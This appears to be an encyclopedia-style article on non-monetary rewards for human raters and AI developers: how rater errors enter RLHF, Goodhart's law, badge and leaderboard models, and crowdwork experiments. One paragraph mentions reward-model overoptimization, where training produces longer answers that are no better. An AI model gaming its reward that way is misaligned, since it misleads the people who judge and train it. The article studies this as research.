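# Non-monetary incentives for human raters and AI developers, and how they are gamed

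## Non-monetary rewards and the people they are meant to move

Non-monetary rewards are what people gain from work besides pay: a sense of purpose, thanks, an award, a place in a ranking, authorship of a paper, or credit for doing good. Organisations offer them alongside wages or instead of them. In artificial intelligence, they affect two groups. Raters label data, write examples or judge outputs, and companies use this work to train and evaluate AI systems. AI developers are the researchers, engineers and companies that build those systems.

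Developers commission most ratings, and some ratings become public scores that the developers' own standing depends on. A reward that leads raters to work faster and less carefully can also change how a finished model behaves.

### How a judgement reaches a model

Companies train language models on raters' judgements mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. A company first trains a language model to follow users' requests. Raters then compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the company trains a separate model, the reward model, on their choices to give any answer a single score. Finally, the company trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In this last step, the reward model replaces the raters and reproduces their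 errors.

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a classical formula for ranking players from match results. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

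*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a careless rater as one who gives a considered judgement with some probability and otherwise picks at random. Suppose attentive raters would prefer answer A 80% of the time, but half of all judgements are random. The recorded share for A is then 65%, and the gap between the two answers' fitted scores shrinks from about 1.39 to 0.62. Answer A still scores higher, and the company can detect this with enough labels.

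Hurried raters may share a shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer. This does more harm than picking at random, because the errors all point one way and extra labels do not cancel them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar argument about raters under prolonged stress, though they offer a hypothesis and no data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a possible consequence, in which a reward model learns to score length where length happens to correlate with quality, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

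The choice of whose judgements to keep can change the training signal a good deal. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent raters from two existing datasets of human ratings. The majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The removed raters were not necessarily careless, since a conscientious rater with no settled view may also answer differently the second time.

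Ratings are also used to score models in evaluations. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now named Arena, a user submits a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for one or declares a tie. The site fits a version of the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, this time with one score per AI model, and ranks the models by score. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first. They searched for the most influential votes to remove, so the same number of random careless votes would rarely have as large an effect. Rankings from MT-bench, a test with expert raters and purpose-written prompts, were less sensitive to such removals.

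Language models now generate much of the training data that people used to write. Lambert reports that leading companies nevertheless treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that benchmarks still need people to establish the correct answers.

### Who the raters are

Crowdworkers on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific do short paid tasks, which may take seconds or minutes. Contracted experts and freelancers do longer, better-paid work. Lambert writes that professional workforces generate the data for the most popular language models, and he describes a contract of about $500,000 as small.

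Selection can reward a particular kind of judgement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. The company counted it against candidates if they agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. OpenAI was open about wanting its researchers' preferences in the model, so the test suited its aim. A company that wanted raters' own opinions would not get them from this test, because candidates would have a reason to guess what the researchers thought.

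Volunteers, such as people who vote on Arena or click a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, rate without pay, often while using a product for their own purposes. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers are not feasible with such anonymous users. Conference reviewers judge other researchers' papers, usually also without pay. Although their reviews do not train models in the way that preference labels do, the work is similar in that an organiser can easily count reviews but cannot easily see how carefully a reviewer has read.

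All rating work has that difficulty. Economists describe a principal, who wants a job done, and an agent, who does it and whose effort the principal cannot observe. Liu and colleagues apply this model to a company and its raters. They add that the problem is harder for language tasks than it was for image labelling, because two attentive people may reasonably prefer different answers, so disagreement doesn't prove that either was careless. They study a cash bonus, but a badge or an award must also be tied to something observable.

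### Five kinds of reward

The non-monetary rewards covered here fall into five kinds. They differ in who grants them, whether one person's gain is another's loss, and what a person must do to earn them.

| Reward | Example | Who grants it | Scarce? | What counts towards it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A company tells raters that their labels will make a medical chatbot safer | The rater, who has to believe the claim | No | Usually nothing |
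| Recognition | A website gives a badge for a hundred answers | An organiser or other users | Awards often are; thanks and badges are not | Visible actions, or someone's good opinion |
| Rank | A company's model takes first place on a leaderboard | Whoever runs the ranking | Always | A score relative to others |
| Authorship or academic prestige | A dataset project names its contributors as co-authors | Project leaders, journals, colleagues | Partly: a very long author list may be worth less to each author | Accepted contributions, papers, citations |
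| Moral credit | A developer wins praise for a safety pledge | The public, or the person's own conscience | Usually not | Acts and statements that others can see |

An appeal to purpose involves no tally, so raters have nothing to inflate, but the organiser also can't easily tell whether the appeal worked and may be tempted to overstate how much the labels matter. Every rater can earn a badge with a fixed threshold, and those who have earned it have no further reason to keep count, whereas the leader in a ranking can lose first place at any time. A company seeking moral credit can publish a pledge in a day, but outsiders may need years to learn whether the company kept it.

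One achievement can bring several non-monetary rewards at once. Developers whose model tops a leaderboard gain rank and probably some academic prestige, so it is often hard to tell which reward motivated them.

### Rewarding A while hoping for B

Management research usually traces the problem with all such rewards to Steven Kerr's 1975 article on organisations that reward one behaviour while hoping for another. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), starts from the premise that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do those, or pretend to, often to the near exclusion of everything else.

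Some of his cases involve rewards other than money. Society hopes that professors will teach well but rewards them for publications, and good teaching earns at most an occasional award with "fleeting prestige". Voters hope candidates will explain what their programmes will cost, but withhold support from those who do.

His fullest example is an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. The company measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint, but customers complained only when they received too little. It also had a target for the share of claims paid within two days, and writing to a doctor to clear up a doubtful claim would have lowered that share. New employees soon learned the informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" Rating work also has a speed target, an error measure that catches only some errors, and workers who can see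 which ones it misses.

Kerr names four causes. Managers like simple numerical standards, some parts of a job are far more visible than others, and concerns about fairness or morality sometimes override efficiency. The fourth cause is hypocrisy, where an organisation is getting the behaviour it really wants, whatever it claims. This last cause is relevant to AI because a company that asks for careful labels may be content with cheap ones.

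The article argues from examples and does not measure how common such systems are. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, also dispute the word "folly". They argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to do it. A rating project that needs both volume and care might reward volume and rely on professional pride for care. Whether that is wise depends on how much pride the raters take in their work. Kerr grants that some people do good work without formal reward, but he thinks the organisation is then lucky and has done nothing to bring it about. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, take nearly the opposite view and would build data collection around contributors' own motivation.

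Later research focused more on monetary rewards than on other kinds. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticizes accounting research for narrowing Kerr's broad idea of a reward system to pay plans alone.

### Proxies, gaming and Goodhart's law

A proxy is the measure that an organisation rewards in place of its goal, such as the number of reviews when the goal is careful reviews. Gaming is raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people are rewarded for it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when an authority tries to use it for control.

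*Embedded Agency* (2019) repeats a list of four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant drew up in 2018. The rating examples here are illustrations.

- Regressional: proxy and goal match only imperfectly, so selecting on the proxy picks up something else as well. A rater with the top score in one week was partly lucky.
- Extremal: the match holds in the ordinary range and fails outside it. Careful raters may take a little longer over each item, but a rater who takes an hour has probably gone to lunch.
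- Causal: proxy and goal go together only because something else produces both. Long reviews may be better because their writers had more to say, and padding a short one does not improve it.
- Adversarial: somebody manipulates the proxy on purpose.

Only the adversarial mechanism requires intent, so a measure can fail even when everyone behaves honestly, and its failure alone does not prove that anyone gamed it.

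A proxy under pressure does not always fail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) examines the expected value of a goal G among cases where a proxy M exceeds some level, as that level rises towards M's maximum. In the strong form of the law, G falls to its minimum. In the weak form, M and G stop being correlated, and pushing M further probably brings no progress. In the benign form, M becomes uninformative but G reaches its maximum. Raters' accuracy on test questions could follow the benign form: if all raters become careful, the small differences left between their scores mean nothing, but the labels are good.

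### More, better, gamed or fraudulent

Reports that a reward "worked" often conflate four different results. For example, a conference might give a badge to every reviewer who completes ten reviews, and the number of reviews might then go up.

- There may be more output, with reviewers writing more reviews of the same quality as before.
- There may be better output, with reviews that help authors and editors more. The badge does not count this.
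- Reviewers may be gaming within the rules, for instance by picking the shortest papers and writing three lines on each.
- There may be fraud, as when a reviewer declares that they have read a paper they never opened. Fraud is gaming with a lie or a broken rule added.

The insurance company in Kerr's article shows how far people can game a rule without fraud. Staff lost their whole annual raise if they were absent three times in six months, and the company counted each absence once, however long it lasted. An employee on a second absence could therefore protect the raise by staying off sick until the first was more than six months old.

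The count alone does not show which of these results occurred, and several can occur together. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, a paper on Britain's public health service, similarly argues that when reported figures meet an official target, neither the government nor the public can tell whether all is well or one of three other things has happened. *What's measured is what matters*, on the same health service, argues that governing by targets assumes that a part can stand for the whole and that problems of measurement and gaming do not matter.

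Telling the results apart requires a second measure that nobody is rewarded for. In rating work, this is usually a set of audit items, which are tasks with known answers that the organiser mixes in with the real ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that audit items should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary tasks. If raters can recognise them, they can be careful only on those items, which makes the audit another proxy they can game.

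### What there is to go on

Few studies directly test how non-monetary rewards affect the people who rate language models, and companies publish little about this work. Lambert describes the collection of preference data as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and his open questions include how professional raters compare with volunteers. Much of the evidence therefore comes from similar work, including image labelling, question-and-answer websites, software projects and peer review. How well it applies to rating language models has to be judged case by case.

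The evidence also varies in kind. Theory predicts what a reward should do if people want certain things. Experiments compare people who are given a reward with people who are not. Records of working systems show what contributors did before and after a badge or ranking appeared. Case reports describe single episodes, often failures. In surveys, raters and researchers report what motivates them, and audits of company documents compare what developers have promised with what they have published.

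## Theory: when recognition adds effort and when it shifts effort to the measure

An economic model predicts how people would behave from assumptions about what they want and what a reward depends on. Such models can show the conditions under which a reward may backfire even when everyone behaves sensibly, but not whether raters or AI developers meet those conditions or how large the effect would be. Economists and computer scientists developed the main models with blood donors, schoolteachers and website users in mind, so the applications to raters are illustrations.

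### Motives that other people have to guess

People who do something useful for others may enjoy helping, want what they get in return, or want to look generous. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, build a model in which onlookers see what a person does but have to guess the motive. In slightly simplified notation, each person picks the contribution a that maximises

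(v + p·y)·a − C(a) + μ·E(v | a, y) − ν·E(p | a, y).

Here v is how much the person values contributing for its own sake, y is the material reward per unit contributed, p is how much the person wants that reward, and C(a) is the burden of the time and effort involved. The last two terms cover reputation. E(v | a, y) is onlookers' best estimate of v given the contribution and the reward, and μ is how much the person cares about that estimate. E(p | a, y) is their estimate of p, and ν is how much the person minds looking greedy.

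The onlooker can also be the same person later. People remember what they did more easily than why they did it, so they judge their own character partly by their past actions. The model can therefore apply to crowdworkers who work alone and are never publicly named.

A large contribution is good evidence of public spirit when there is no reward. A reward also attracts people who mainly want the reward, so the same contribution becomes weaker evidence. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. In this model, crowding out happens because contributing does less for people's reputations, though they care about the cause as much as before.

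A numerical case shows how the total can fall. Suppose that v and p vary independently across people, that nobody minds looking greedy (ν = 0), that everyone cares equally about looking generous, and that C(a) = a²/2. The average contribution is then

v̄ + p̄·y + μ / (1 + θ²y²),

where v̄ and p̄ are averages and θ is the spread of p divided by the spread of v. Take v̄ = 4, p̄ = 1, μ = 15 and θ = 0.2, which are close to values that Bénabou and Tirole use in an illustration. Without a reward the average contribution is 19. A reward of 5 adds 5 through the material motive but removes 7.5 of the reputational motive, which leaves 16.5. A reward of 15 raises the average to 20.5. In this example, a moderate reward does worse than none and a large one does better.

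If people mind looking greedy, even a tiny reward can cause a sharp drop in participation. The turning point comes when the reward exceeds the value of what people give up to take part, because taking part is then visibly profitable. For people whose time is worth something, that point may be well above zero. A volunteer labeller given a token payment still visibly loses by taking part, but one paid a good hourly rate does not.

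Bénabou and Tirole compare their predictions with an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson on 238 people's willingness to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52% of women and 28% of men agreed. A payment of about $7 cut the women's share to 30% and raised the men's to 37%, though the men's increase was not statistically significant. When participants could give the payment to charity, the women's share returned to 53%. The model fits these results if women care more than men about appearing compassionate, which the experiment did not measure. If women were simply more altruistic, that would explain their higher rate without payment, but not why the payment put them off.

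A non-monetary reward can enter the model in two ways. A certificate that helps someone find a job works like the material reward y, since people may want it for selfish reasons. A public thank-you makes the contribution more visible and so increases the weight of reputation. Many rewards do both. The model may explain why charities hand out mugs and umbrellas with a logo. Such gifts are cheap, most people value them about equally, and using one displays the donation. Because hardly anyone would donate to get a mug, the mug casts little doubt on the donor's motive.

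### Why a second public reward adds less

Publicity has a limit because some people care much more about their image than others do. The more public a good deed is, the more onlookers suspect that the person did it for show. Let x stand for how visible contributions are, so that it multiplies everyone's concern for reputation. If everyone cared equally about their image, onlookers could allow for it, and the contribution that comes from image motivation would grow in proportion to x.

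Suppose that there is no material reward, that v and μ each have a variance of 1, and that μ averages 1. Let ρ be the weight onlookers give to good motives when they interpret a higher contribution. With the same cost function as before, the model's equations reduce to

ρ + x²ρ³ = 1,

and the average contribution due to image motivation is x·ρ. This comes to 0.68 when x = 1, to 1.00 when x = 2 and to 1.21 when x = 3. The first increase in publicity adds 0.32 and an equal second increase adds 0.21. At high levels, the contribution grows only with the cube root of x, so an organiser would need eight times the publicity to double it.

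Two rewards that both improve a person's image can therefore partly replace each other. *Knowing that You Matter, Matters!* (Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang, 2014) uses this argument to explain an experiment in which 413 students typed survey data into a database. Telling students that the work was important raised output by about 14%, and a symbolic award for the hardest worker raised it by about 19% among those who thought the work pointless. The award had no further effect on students who already thought the work important.

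Bénabou and Tirole show that extra publicity still adds to the total, though less and less, whereas the experiment found no increase. A small payment per questionnaire did raise output further among the students who thought the work important, so they had not reached their limit. They may have felt that a smiley button added nothing to work that already seemed worthwhile, which would be a different explanation from suspicion about motives.

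A reward's effect on someone's reputation also depends on how many other people have earned it. Suppose v runs from 0 to 1 and most people are near the top. If hardly anyone takes part in some good work, the average v of those who do is only a third of a point higher than that of those who don't. If nearly everyone takes part, the gap is two thirds of a point, because the few who stay out must care very little. Shame at staying out therefore grows as participation spreads. When most people are near the bottom, the gap is instead largest when participation is rare. A public list of raters who passed an accuracy check could put growing pressure on the rest if most raters are conscientious. An award for exceptional devotion would lose some of its honour as more people won it.

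The model covers only one decision, so it leaves out moral licensing, in which people use earlier good deeds to excuse later bad ones. It also includes the size of a contribution but not its quality.

### Speed and care in the same job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several parts, some easier for an employer to measure than others. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not capture. The model supports that fear under certain conditions, even for teachers who enjoy teaching and never cheat.

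A small version of the model shows the mechanism in rating work. Suppose a rater chooses speed s and care c to maximise

w·s + m·c − ½(s² + c² + 2k·s·c).

The rater gains w in status for each unit of speed, for instance on a leaderboard that counts finished items. The rater's own concern for accuracy is m. The last part is the cost of effort, and k, which lies between −1 and 1, determines how speed and care affect each other's cost. If k is positive, working faster makes care more tiring. At the best choice, one more unit of speed costs exactly what it brings, and so does one more unit of care:

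w = s + k·c and m = c + k·s.

Solving these two equations gives

s = (w − k·m) / (1 − k²) and c = (m − k·w) / (1 − k²).

The table sets m = 1. A speed of 0 stands for the rater's normal, unhurried pace.

| Status per unit of speed (w) | k = 0.5: speed | k = 0.5: care | k = 0: speed | k = 0: care | k = −0.5: speed | k = −0.5: care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
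| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

When k = 0.5, tripling the status reward cuts care from 1 to 0.33. The rater values accuracy as much as before, but hurrying makes it harder to achieve. If the reward, w, reaches 2, care falls to zero. When k = 0, the reward increases speed without affecting care. When k is negative, it increases both. This might happen while a rater is learning, because someone who knows the guidelines by heart can be both faster and more accurate. The same leaderboard could therefore increase care among beginners and reduce it among experienced raters who can only gain speed by reading less.

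The reallocation of effort is a separate effect from crowding out, and the two can add up. Suppose k = 0.5, w rises from 0.5 to 1, and the leaderboard also makes the work feel like a game, so m falls from 1 to 0.8. Care then drops from 1 to 0.4. The stronger pull of speed (w) accounts for 0.33 of this drop, and the rater's weaker concern for being right (m) accounts for the other 0.27. A company that checks only accuracy would see only the total drop and might choose the wrong remedy. Slowing the pace would reduce the pull of speed but would not restore a rater's interest in being right.

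### What an organiser can do about it

If the company can also measure care, it can give status for that too. Let u be the status per unit of measured care, so that m + u replaces m in the solution. With k = 0.5, a company that raises w from 0.5 to 1 can keep care at 1 by setting u = 0.25, and speed rises from 0 to 0.5. At w = 1.5 it needs u = 0.5, and speed reaches 1. Speed rises less than it would without the reward for care, but the rater loses no accuracy.

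This works only if the measure captures care on all the items. If raters can recognise audit items, they give ordinary items less attention, both to work faster and to focus on the audit. The job then has three parts: speed, care on audit items, and care on ordinary items. The company wants care on ordinary items most but still can't observe it.

A company that cannot measure care has to decide whether speed is worth the loss. If a unit of speed is worth A to the company and a unit of care is worth B, each extra unit of w changes the value of the work by

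(A − k·B) / (1 − k²).

With k = 0.5, rewarding speed helps only if a unit of speed is worth more than half a unit of care. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the same condition for teachers. If the unmeasured part of a job is valuable enough, the best reward for the measured part can be zero or negative.

They reach a more extreme result for a builder renovating a house. The builder can divide time freely between something hard to measure, such as attention to detail, and something easy to measure, such as finishing on time. The house owner gets nothing of value if the builder neglects detail altogether. In this model, any bonus for finishing on time draws all of the builder's attention to the deadline, so a fixed price is best. It works because the builder enjoys working up to a point and doesn't mind how that time is divided, so the owner can ask for careful work. A crowdworker who prefers to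 finish early and take another paid task would have a reason to rush even without a leaderboard.

The model also suggests remedies other than changing the reward. An employer can assign the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, and offer strong incentives only to the first. A data company might have one team remove obvious spam, with a public count of items cleared, and another team handle the difficult comparisons without any count. An employer can also restrict the competing activity. If a company caps the number of items a rater may finish in an hour, raters can't gain status by going faster than the cap, and the company does not need to know how carefully anyone reads.

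Some evidence from ordinary firms fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite Anderson and Schmittlein, who found that electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. This supports the idea that measurement shapes how firms organise work, but it doesn't show how much a given reward lowers quality, and the rewards were money. Unlike money, status costs an organiser almost nothing to hand out, so no budget limits how much of it a leaderboard can give for the wrong thing.

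### Why effort rises before a badge

The status reward w stayed constant in the rating example. A threshold badge instead gives the whole reward when a person's count of actions reaches the threshold, and nothing before or after. *Steering User Behavior with Badges* (Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2013) models how this affects a person's activity over time.

In the model, each user has a preferred mix of activities, such as asking questions, answering them, voting, and doing things away from the website. A user who chooses a different mix loses utility equal to the squared distance from the preferred one. A badge gives the user a fixed benefit in every period after they earn it. After each action, the user also has some chance of leaving for good and never enjoying the badge.

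The model is solved by working backwards from the threshold. Once users have the badge, they gain nothing by changing their mix of actions, so they return to the mix they prefer. Just before the threshold, shifting a large share of their activity towards the counted action is worth the discomfort. Users further from the threshold are less certain to earn the badge, so they shift less. If users have a 2% chance of leaving after each action, one who needs 100 more actions has at most a 13% chance of staying long enough, while one who needs ten has up to an 82% chance.

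A badge can increase participation by drawing effort from outside the site, or it can only shift effort from other activities on the site to the one it rewards. Both effects appeared in the records of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Voting there rose before users earned voting badges, then quickly fell back to nearly its earlier level.

Anderson and colleagues also conclude that the best threshold for a badge is often surprisingly hard to reach, because a badge that users earn early soon stops motivating them. If a site offers several badges for the same activity, their thresholds should be far apart and the badges about equally valuable. The model counts a hasty vote the same as a considered one, so this advice covers only how much users do and which activities they choose.

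Combined with the model for speed and care, this model predicts that the reward for speed in effect rises as a rater approaches a badge for finished items. If k is positive, care should then fall. With k = 0.5, a rise in w from 0.5 to 1.5 near the threshold would cut care from 1 to 0.33, and care would recover once the rater had the badge. A series of badges would therefore create repeated periods of less careful ratings, which a monthly average of accuracy might hide.

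### Fixed standards and rankings

Organisers can give a badge to everyone who reaches a fixed level or only to the top contributors. Easley and Ghosh (2016), in *Incentives, gamification, and game theory*, contrast Stack Overflow, which awarded badges for fixed levels of contribution, with Amazon and Yahoo! Answers, which recognised top contributors. People can work out exactly what they must do to meet a fixed standard, whereas meeting a relative one depends on what everyone else does.

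Even a fixed badge may have a value that depends on other people. Immorlica, Stoddard and Syrgkanis (2013), in *Social Status and Badge Design*, assume that people want badges only for the status they bring, and that a badge brings less status as more people earn it. A user with ability v who contributes b gets

S(t) − b/v,

where t is the share of other users who hold an equal or better badge, and S is the value of the resulting status. Suppose that S(t) = 1 − t and that ten raters are competing. If three of them earn the only badge, two of the nine others match each holder, so the badge is worth 0.78. If eight earn it, it is worth 0.22. An organiser who makes a badge easier may therefore reach more people but give each of them less reason to work. Anderson and colleagues treat a badge's value as fixed, so their model does not capture this.

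Immorlica and colleagues find that a site gets the largest total contribution by ranking everyone above a minimum and putting everyone below it in a single bottom class. Simpler systems can do nearly as well or very badly, depending on what kind of status people want.

If people mainly want to avoid being at the bottom, one well-chosen threshold produces at least a quarter of the best possible total contribution, while a full ranking with no minimum can produce an arbitrarily small share of it. A full ranking separates even the weakest contributors, so a stronger person can escape the bottom with little effort by doing slightly more than they do. With a threshold, that person has to reach the threshold to escape the bottom.

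If each step up is worth more than the last, the results reverse. A full ranking then produces at least half of the best total, while a single threshold can fail completely, because people who have passed it have no higher place to reach. Developers of leading AI models may fit this case, since first place on a leaderboard probably attracts far more attention than fifth. A crowdworker who fears removal from a project may care more about staying out of the bottom group. If so, a ranking that suits one group would work poorly for the other.

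The earlier *Contests for Status* (Moldovanu, Sela and Shi, 2007) found that the best system always puts exactly one person in the top class. For many common distributions of ability, including the bell curve, many classes are best, though two classes still bring at least half as much output as the best system. For certain other distributions, two classes are best. Immorlica and colleagues show that the earlier optimum can perform arbitrarily badly under other assumptions about how people value status. An organiser would need to know how ability varies and what kind of status people want, and would rarely know either.

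In both models, the "best" ranking is the one that produces the largest total contribution. Immorlica and colleagues note that a site could count only contributions above a certain quality. This is reasonable when quality is easy to check, as when a program either runs or crashes. But when raters compare two chatbot answers, the site would again have to measure how careful they are, and a ranking that maximizes the number of labels may lower their quality.

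In *Beyond monetary incentives*, Feyisetan and Simperl (2019) had workers label names in Twitter posts while competing on a live leaderboard. Only the top one, five or ten were paid. The contests produced labels about twice as fast as ordinary paid work, and rewarding more places increased output and kept more people working. Workers tended to leave when they thought they would not win, as one would expect if effort depends on the chance of a reward. Quality did not change significantly overall, though it might suffer on some kinds of task. The leaderboard ranked workers by a rough estimate of quality as well as by the number of tasks, which may have protected accuracy. Because rank determined pay, the effect of rank cannot be separated from the effect of money.

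### When agreement is the score

An organiser who does not know the right answers can reward raters for agreeing with each other. Ghosh notes in *Game Theory and Incentives in Human Computation Systems* that most systems that use people to solve problems computers find difficult rely on social and psychological rewards. The ESP game, a well-known example, paired strangers over the internet and showed both the same image. They could not communicate, and they earned points when both typed the same word, which the game's designers then used as a label for the image.

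The rule rewards accuracy because the image is the main thing the two players share. It also rewards any other way of guessing what a stranger will type. Suppose the picture shows a golden retriever on a beach. Each player can type the obvious word, "dog", or look more closely and type "retriever". A match on either word earns 10 points, and looking closely takes effort equivalent to losing 2 points. One player's payoffs are as follows.

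| | Partner types "dog" | Partner types "retriever" |
|---|---|---|
| Player types "dog" | 10 | 0 |
| Player types "retriever" | −2 | 8 |

If both players type "dog", neither gains by switching alone. The same is true if both type "retriever", but each then earns 8 instead of 10. A player should choose "retriever" only if the partner is more than 60% likely to do the same. For players who are strangers and can't talk to each other, "dog" is both safer and more profitable.

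Jain and Parkes (2013), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, analyse a fuller version in which players choose how much effort to put into finding words and what order to enter them in. If players want to match as early as possible, both making little effort and entering common words first is an equilibrium. No one has to cheat, and the resulting labels may all be correct, but they are the labels least useful to a search engine. Jain and Parkes also show that a scoring system that changes which matches players prefer can support an equilibrium with more effort. In the example, doubling the points for matching on "retriever" lowers the required confidence from 60% to 40%, although both players typing "dog" remains an equilibrium.

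To stop every pair from typing "dog", the game could show labels that players had already agreed on as forbidden words to later pairs. But the forbidden words also revealed what was in the picture. Someone who sees "dog" and "beach" on the list can guess "sand" or "sea" without looking at the picture.

In *Rethinking the ESP Game*, Robertson, Vojnović and Weber (2009) wrote a program that did something similar, using statistics about which labels tend to occur together without analysing the image. The program agreed with its human partner on a label for 69% of all images, and for 81% of those with at least one forbidden word. High agreement was therefore poor evidence that both players had looked at the picture. The labels could still be true, but many added little to what the existing labels already implied. The paper proposed giving more points for labels that a program would find harder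 to predict.

If a company scores raters of language models by their agreement with other raters, they have the same reason to guess what the others will prefer. The high agreement the company sees could then reflect only a shared guess about other people's taste.

### Testable predictions

Together, the models predict that a non-monetary reward will serve its purpose only under fairly specific conditions. Each prediction below could be false in rating work.

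- Status for speed should reduce accuracy only where speed and care compete. An organiser can check this beforehand by asking some raters to work faster, without any reward, and seeing whether their errors increase. If errors do not increase, a leaderboard for speed should do little harm unless it also weakens the raters' own concern for accuracy.
- Status for measured care should protect accuracy only if raters cannot tell which items count. Otherwise accuracy should rise on audit items that raters can recognise and stay flat or fall on equally difficult hidden ones.
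- A second public reward should add less than the first. If publicly thanking raters helps just as much after an appeal to purpose as before it, image motivation is probably not what drives both effects.
- Errors should cluster just before a badge threshold and become less common afterwards. If the extra work before the threshold is as accurate as the rest, the badge has added effort without taking any from care.
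- A full ranking should lose the effort of people who have no realistic hope of rising, unless they also fear being last. A badge with a fixed threshold should keep more of them working, as long as the threshold is within reach.
- Rewards for agreement should make labels more predictable as raters gain experience. If a program that never sees the items can match the raters' answers as often as they match each other, the score no longer shows that anyone is looking.

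## Experiments with purpose, awards and rank

In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who gets a reward. If the groups are large enough, a difference that later appears between them is probably due to the reward. Most of the experiments closest to rating work offered people small one-off jobs, such as marking cells in medical images or typing survey answers into a database. Researchers can easily count output in such jobs, and in some they can also check accuracy against a known answer. Output and accuracy often did not rise or fall together.

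### Telling raters what their labels are for

Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, hired 2,471 workers in the United States and India through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The job was to click on the centre of every cell in a medical image. Each image held 90 cells and took about five minutes. Workers earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 cents for the next and so on down to 2 cents, and could stop whenever they liked. They did not know they were in an experiment.

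The researchers divided the workers at random among three framings:

- Purpose: a video thanked the workers and explained that medical researchers had more images than they could label. It called the objects "cancerous tumor cells".
- No context: the video gave the same instructions but no reason for the work, and called the cells "objects of interest".
- Discarded: workers saw the no-context video, and the researchers also warned them that nobody would record their labels.

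| | Purpose | No context | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Images per recruited worker | 5.7 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Cells marked within five pixels of the centre | 93.0% | 90.4% | 88.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

The third row multiplies the share of workers who took part by the average number of images they labelled. By that measure, the purpose framing produced about 23% more labelled images than giving no context. The rise in the share who labelled five or more images is also very unlikely to be due to chance. The discard warning had no clear effect on how much work people did.

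The accuracy results are harder to interpret because the table averages each worker's accuracy, so a worker who labelled one image counts as much as one who labelled seventy. In their main analysis, Chandler and Kapelner gave every image equal weight, which is closer to what a buyer of labels would care about. With this weighting, the purpose framing improved accuracy on the two-pixel measure by only 0.7 percentage points, with a margin of error from a loss of about 2.6 points to a gain of about 4. The discard warning lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, which chance is unlikely to explain.

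The two ways of averaging differ partly because of the most prolific workers. Accuracy was about 14 points lower on images after a worker's tenth than on the first five. Some of these workers may have tired, and others probably rushed from the start and so got through more images. Either way, a framing that persuades people to keep going adds more of this less accurate work, which can hide a small improvement in how carefully people work.

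The fall in accuracy among workers told that their labels would be discarded may have had more to do with the lack of checking than with the lack of purpose. Mechanical Turk penalises workers who submit bad work, but those who know that nobody will keep their labels have no rejection to fear. In a survey afterwards, the discarded group rated the job almost as meaningful as the no-context group did, at 3.4 against 3.5 on a five-point scale. Workers in the discarded group still found most of the cells, and the fall was mainly in how precisely they clicked.

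The purpose framing combined a reason for the work with thanks, so a company that copied only the explanation might get a smaller effect. Workers in the purpose group earned about 5% less per hour than those without context, though this gap could easily be due to chance. Chandler and Kapelner had expected Indian workers to respond less to purpose because they more often depend on the platform for their main income, but found no sign of this.

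Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues (2011), in *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance*, found a more favourable effect on quality. Their workers, also on Mechanical Turk, examined images of blood cells for malaria. The researchers varied the pay and described the employer as either a non-profit working to save lives or a commercial drug maker. Workers were more accurate when the employer was described as a non-profit, but higher pay did not improve accuracy. Paying people did not weaken the effect of the good cause, contrary to what crowding out would predict.

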